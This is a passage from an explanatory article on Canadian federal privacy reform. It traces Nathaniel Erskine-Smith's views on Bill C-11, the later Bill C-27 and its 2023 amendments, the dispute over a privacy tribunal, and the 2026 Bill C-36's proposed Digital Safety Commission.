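In the same part of his speech, Erskine-Smith said he had written and spoken in support of a right to be forgotten. He didn't say whether he meant a right to have a company delete one's data or a right to have a search engine remove links to information about oneself. C-11 would have created the first right, and Bains gave the example of deleting a social media profile. On request, a company would have had to delete information it had collected from someone and make sure its service providers did the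 same, unless the law, a reasonable contract term or another person's inseparable data prevented it (section 55).

A right to delete information "collected from" a person would not clearly cover a search result linking to someone else's article about them. That question is now before the courts under PIPEDA. In August 2026, the Commissioner asked the Federal Court to order Google to remove specific search results after it refused to follow his recommendations, according to Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case* (2026).

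### Auditing algorithms

C-11 would have required companies to publish a general account of any automated systems they used to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that could significantly affect people (section 62). People could also have asked a company to explain an automated prediction, recommendation or decision about them and how it had obtained the information used (section 63). Erskine-Smith welcomed this but wanted to go beyond "algorithmic explainability to some kind of algorithmic accountability".

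Charlie Angus asked Erskine-Smith how to achieve that for the algorithms that push extremist content and Holocaust denial on social media. Erskine-Smith said he wasn't certain what the perfect solution was. He mentioned the algorithmic impact assessments developed by the Treasury Board, which oversees the federal administration. He also wanted a publicYbody, potentially the Privacy Commissioner, to be able to "look under the hood" and audit algorithms for their good and bad effects.

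An audit can reveal patterns that an explanation of a single decision can't. A woman refused a loan might learn which of her details the lender's system used, but not whether it also turns down most applicants from her neighbourhood. An auditor with access to the whole system could check. C-11's audit power was too narrow for this because it required grounds to suspect a breach of the privacy rules, and a system could comply with all of those rules and still promote the material that Angus described. Erskine-Smith recognised that such effects raised "bigger conversations" about democracy that went beyond consumer privacy, but he did not say how far a privacy regulator's mandate should extend into them.

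### Political parties

C-11 applied mainly to commercial activities, so it left out political parties. Masse criticised this, and Elizabeth May of the Green Party planned an amendment to include them, noting that parties in British Columbia already had to meet provincial privacy requirements. Erskine-Smith agreed that parties "ought to be subject to privacy legislation". He was not sure the legislation had to be PIPEDA, but thought PIPEDA might well be the place if the government was making no other effort.

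Ali Ehsassi, the Liberal who had split his speaking time with Erskine-Smith, gave the government's answer. In openparliament.ca's record of the debate, Ehsassi said that the bill dealt with commercial activities and that the Elections Modernization Act already ensured that parties behaved responsibly. That act required parties to publish a privacy policy but gave the Privacy Commissioner no power to enforce it. The point about commercial activities is also weak, because section 6 of C-11 extended the privacy rules to any organisation listed in a schedule, and Parliament could have added the federal parties to that list.

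## Bill C-27, the 2023 amendments and what followed

François-Philippe Champagne, who had succeeded Bains as industry minister, introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. Its first two parts revised the privacy act and tribunal proposed in C-11, and its third proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Erskine-Smith had expected to improve C-11 in committee, but he had very little visible effect on C-27.

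### Erskine-Smith's record on C-27

Erskine-Smith's known record on the bill consists of two votes. At second reading on 24 April 2023, MPs voted on the privacy and tribunal parts separately from the AI part. The House of Commons' *Journals No. 183* (2023) lists him in favour both times. The first vote passed by 205 to 109 and the second by 203 to 112. He could have split his vote, as did Kevin Vuong, an independent who supported the privacy and tribunal parts but opposed the AI part.

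The votes are weak evidence of his view of the details. Brian Masse, who had attacked C-11's tribunal, and Elizabeth May, who had wanted that bill to cover political parties, also voted yes both times.

There is no known speech, committee remark or article by Erskine-Smith about C-27, though his *Uncommons* newsletter and podcast may discuss it. His opinion of the 2023 amendments is therefore unknown, and it cannot be inferred from his party's support for the bill.

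For a while, he was well placed to influence the bill. The House of Commons' *Roles* page shows that he joined the industry committee in December 2021, before it received C-27. He left on 25 September 2023, the day before Champagne testified to the committee about the bill. He became housing minister on 20 December 2024, less than three weeks before the bill lapsed.

### What changed from C-11

C-27 kept the Commissioner's order-making power and the tribunal, but it changed several things that Erskine-Smith had raised in 2020.

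| Subject | Bill C-11 | Bill C-27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tribunal members with privacy experience | At least one | At least three |
| Maximum penalties and fines | C$10 million or 3% of global revenue; C$25 million or 5% for offences | The same |
| Breaches that could lead to a penalty | A short list | A longer list, still without the appropriate purposes rule |
| Children's data | No special status | Always sensitive |
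| Notices asking for consent | Plain language | Plain language that the intended audience could reasonably be expected to understand |
| Legitimate interest exception to consent | No | Yes |
| Federal political parties | Not covered | Not covered |

The tribunal would still have had three to six members, so people with privacy experience would have made up at least half of it. That met most of Erskine-Smith's request for more expertise. But the bill still didn't require any members to be judges, and it kept the extra layer of appeal.

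The change to children's data mattered because, under the act, the sensitivity of information affected whether a company could rely on implied consent, how well it had to protect the data and whether its purpose was appropriate. Children also gained a stronger right to deletion under section 55. A games company could have refused an adult's request because its retention policy already scheduled the data for disposal, but it could not have refused a 15-year-old's request on that ground. Section 4 let minors exercise their own rights if they were capable of doing so. However, the bill did not define "minor", and the age of majority is 18 in some provinces and 19 in others.

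The new wording on consent notices largely restored PIPEDA's test of understanding, which C-11 had dropped. A company with teenage customers, for example, would have had to write its notices in language that teenagers could understand.

### The legitimate interest exception

Section 18 of C-27's privacy act let a company collect or use personal information without a person's knowledge or consent if it had a "legitimate interest" in doing so. Suppose a food delivery app wants to study customers' addresses and order times to detect stolen credit cards. It would have had to:

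1. Identify any likely adverse effects on customers, such as blocking an honest person's order.
2. Take reasonable steps to reduce them, perhaps by having an employee review blocked orders.
3. Establish that its interest outweighs any potential adverse effect, that a reasonable person would expect this use, and that the purpose is not to influence customers' behaviour or decisions.
4. Keep a record of the assessment and give it to the Commissioner if he asks.

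The app would also have had to describe the activity in its published privacy information, but would not have had to notify each customer. Like C-11's exception for business activities, this one would not have covered targeted advertising or the sale of addresses to a data broker.

Civil liberties groups objected that the exception let a company weigh its own interests against those of people who might never learn that it had done so. The industry committee heard from several such groups on 2 November 2023, and the witnesses included Daniel Konikoff of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (House of Commons, *Evidence, Number 094*, 2023).

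The GDPR has a similar exception, but it lets a person's interests or fundamental rights override the company's interest, and it gives children particular protection. C-27 referred only to "adverse effect", which a company could more easily read as covering only tangible harm. C-27 was stricter on direct marketing, which the GDPR's preamble accepts as a possible legitimate interest.

The objection is strongest on enforcement. The Commissioner would have seen a company's assessment only if he asked for it, and complaints would rarely have prompted him to ask, for the reason Therrien gave when he sought wider audit powers.

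Erskine-Smith's 2020 rule also let companies forgo explicit consent for uses that a consumer would reasonably expect. It did not address whether companies could act without the consumer's knowledge, so it doesn't show what he would have thought of this exception.

### The 2023 amendments

On 26 September 2023, Champagne told the industry committee that he wanted to "put on the table specifically what our government will propose" to improve the bill, according to a motion quoted by openparliament.ca. He followed this with a letter on 3 October that described three changes to the privacy part:

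- **Fundamental right.** The preamble and the purpose clause would recognise privacy as a fundamental right.
- **Children.** A company would have to consider the special interests of minors when judging whether its purpose was appropriate.
- **Compliance agreements.** An agreement between the Commissioner and a company could include a payment.

The first change would have brought the bill closer to the view of privacy Erskine-Smith set out in 2020. Companies would also have found it harder to argue in close cases that their commercial needs deserved equal weight.

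The third would have given companies more reason to settle, which Therrien had thought C-11 failed to do. But the tribunal would still have decided contested penalties, so the Commissioner would have negotiated without the power to impose a penalty if talks failed.

The letter described the amendments but did not include their final wording. An opposition MP complained that the minister had not produced the documents the committee required, and raised the possibility of treating this as a breach of parliamentary privilege. According to openparliament.ca, Masse proposed a compromise in which the government would deliver only the three privacy amendments by 20 October and the committee would drop its other demands for the time being. He said this would give witnesses the weekend to read the amendments.

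The demand was reasonable, because the committee was asking experts to assess changes they could not read, and lawyers can disagree about a single word in a purpose clause. When Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne testified on 19 October, the Conservative Bernard Généreux remarked that neither Dufresne nor the committee had seen the final text, as openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #90 for Industry, Science and Technology* records.

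### Dufresne's recommendations

Dufresne was friendlier to C-27 than Therrien had been to C-11. In September 2023 he called it an improvement on both PIPEDA and the earlier bill, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. But he had sent Parliament 15 recommendations for changing it. The minister's three amendments adopted some of the most prominent and left out others that mattered for enforcement.

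| Dufresne's recommendation | Among the three amendments? |
| --- | --- |
| Recognise privacy as a fundamental right | Yes |
| Protect children's privacy and best interests | Yes, at least in part |
| Allow more flexible compliance agreements | Yes |
| **Allow penalties for breaching the appropriate purposes rule** | **No** |
| Require privacy impact assessments for high-risk projects | No |
| Let people have data deleted even if a retention policy covers it | No |
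| Shorten the review of the Commissioner's decisions | No |

The gap in the penalties was serious because the appropriate purposes rule applied even when a person had consented. If the delivery app had obtained clear, express consent to record conversations in its customers' kitchens so that it could guess their incomes, the Commissioner might well have found that no reasonable person would consider this appropriate. He could have ordered the app to stop, but he could not have recommended a penalty for breaking the appropriate purposes rule.

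The omission would also have weakened the amendment on children. The government proposed to protect children through the appropriate purposes rule, so a company that ignored their interests would not have faced a penalty for doing so.

At the October hearing, the Liberal Francesco Sorbara asked Dufresne whether his point explained why the act should list privacy as a fundamental right. Dufresne said it was "certainly part of it", according to openparliament.ca. His other recommendations reflected the need for rules and penalties to support that right.

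### The dispute over the tribunal

The committee was still arguing about the tribunal in May 2024, more than a year after it received the bill. In a debate recorded by openparliament.ca, one MP said that every provincial privacy commissioner opposed the tribunal, and quoted Alberta's commissioner, who feared that appeals to it could hinder joint investigations. Federal and provincial commissioners sometimes investigate a company together, and a tribunal that reversed only the federal decision could leave the company with conflicting rulings on the same facts.

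Samir Chhabra, a senior official in the federal industry department, answered on 29 May that the tribunal would make the Commissioner "far more powerful". In the exchange published by openparliament.ca, he contrasted the tribunal with a system in which a company can get "a fresh start with a court". He said the tribunal would have to defer to the Commissioner's findings.

This is a good argument against PIPEDA, under which the Federal Court hears a case afresh, but a poor reply to the tribunal's critics, because the judicial review Therrien preferred already involves deference to the Commissioner.

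On 10 December 2024, Masse moved that the committee have the power to divide C-27 in two, according to openparliament.ca (2024). The privacy and tribunal parts would have become Bill C-27A, which could have gone ahead without the AI part. The bill was still in committee when the session ended in January 2025, and it lapsed before the Champagne amendments were passed.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the industry committee on 23 March 2026 that C-27 had "always felt like a rushed response" to pressure to act on AI. He urged Parliament to prioritize a modern privacy law. At the same hearing, the political scientist Colin Bennett asked for a law that treated privacy as a fundamental human right and gave the Commissioner a full set of enforcement powers, without a tribunal (House of Commons, *Evidence, Number 029*, 2026).

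### Bill C-36

Three months later, on 15 June 2026, Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence and digital innovation, tabled Bill C-36. The bill would grant the first of Bennett's requests but remove the Commissioner from private-sector enforcement altogether. It would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, which the law firm Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes as still based on consent.

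CIPPIC notes that the bill strengthens the language on rights and expands the exceptions to consent. The regulator could make binding orders, and companies could face monetary penalties, prosecution for offences and, under certain conditions, private lawsuits.

Press accounts of the maximum fine differ. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) gave figures of C$10 million and 3% of global revenue. *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026) gave C$25 million or 5%. The two sets of figures match the two tiers in C-11 and C-27, so the lower figures probably apply to regulatory penalties and the higher ones to offences.

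The new regulator would be a Digital Safety Commission, which the government proposed to create through another bill, C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The Privacy Commissioner would lose authority over businesses but continue to oversee how federal institutions handle personal information.

#### The government's case

Solomon presented the bill to the industry committee on the day he tabled it. The House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 045* (2026) records him as saying that it would give Canadians more control over their information, protect children's data and make automated decisions about mortgages or jobs more transparent. It would also create a right to deletion that people could use to take down deepfakes, and help combat surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set a customer's price.

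He tied this to the government's AI strategy, arguing that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it. He said the bill "gives a new regulator real power to hold bad actors accountable". He did not explain in his opening statement why that regulator should be a new commission when an experienced regulator already existed.

A social media company's use of children's data helps determine what it shows them, so there is a plausible case for a single body that examines both. But this overlap does not by itself justify removing the Commissioner, because two regulators can also share evidence and investigate jointly, as the federal and provincial privacy commissioners do.

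#### The critics' case

Geist (2026) called the commission a "super-regulator" and warned that it would be overloaded. He later interviewed David Loukidelis, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia, and reported that Loukidelis thought the transfer "unnecessarily risky" (Geist, 2026, *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 275*). Bennett's testimony in March suggests one of the risks. He mentioned that the Commissioner's office was already investigating ChatGPT, Grok and Clearview AI, and a new body would need time to build the staff and experience for such cases.

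The advocacy group OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* campaign welcomes the recognition of privacy as a fundamental right but objects that the commission would not be independent, because cabinet would appoint it and it would report to Solomon, the minister also responsible for attracting AI investment. Solomon told the industry committee that he wanted to raise the share of Canadian businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034. A regulator that reports to him might be pressured to enforce the law less strictly against the companies he needs.

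Cabinet formally appoints the Privacy Commissioner too, but only after both houses of Parliament approve the choice, and the Commissioner reports to Parliament. Masse had raised a similar worry about political appointments to C-11's tribunal. The worry is more serious for the new commission, because it would replace the Commissioner as the investigator of companies, while the tribunal would mainly have reviewed his work.

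#### Status

C-36 had not become law by late October 2026, when Geist (2026) listed privacy reform among the digital bills Parliament was debating. Parliament Audit reported that even if the bill passes, it is not expected to take effect until about 2030. Until then, PIPEDA would remain in force, and the Commissioner would still be unable to order a company to comply with it.

Erskine-Smith was back on the industry committee by January 2026, according to the House of Commons' *Committee Members* page, and he kept his seat for three weeks after Solomon tabled C-36. He has made no known comment on the bill, including on its provision giving a new commission the powers he proposed in 2018 for the Privacy Commissioner.
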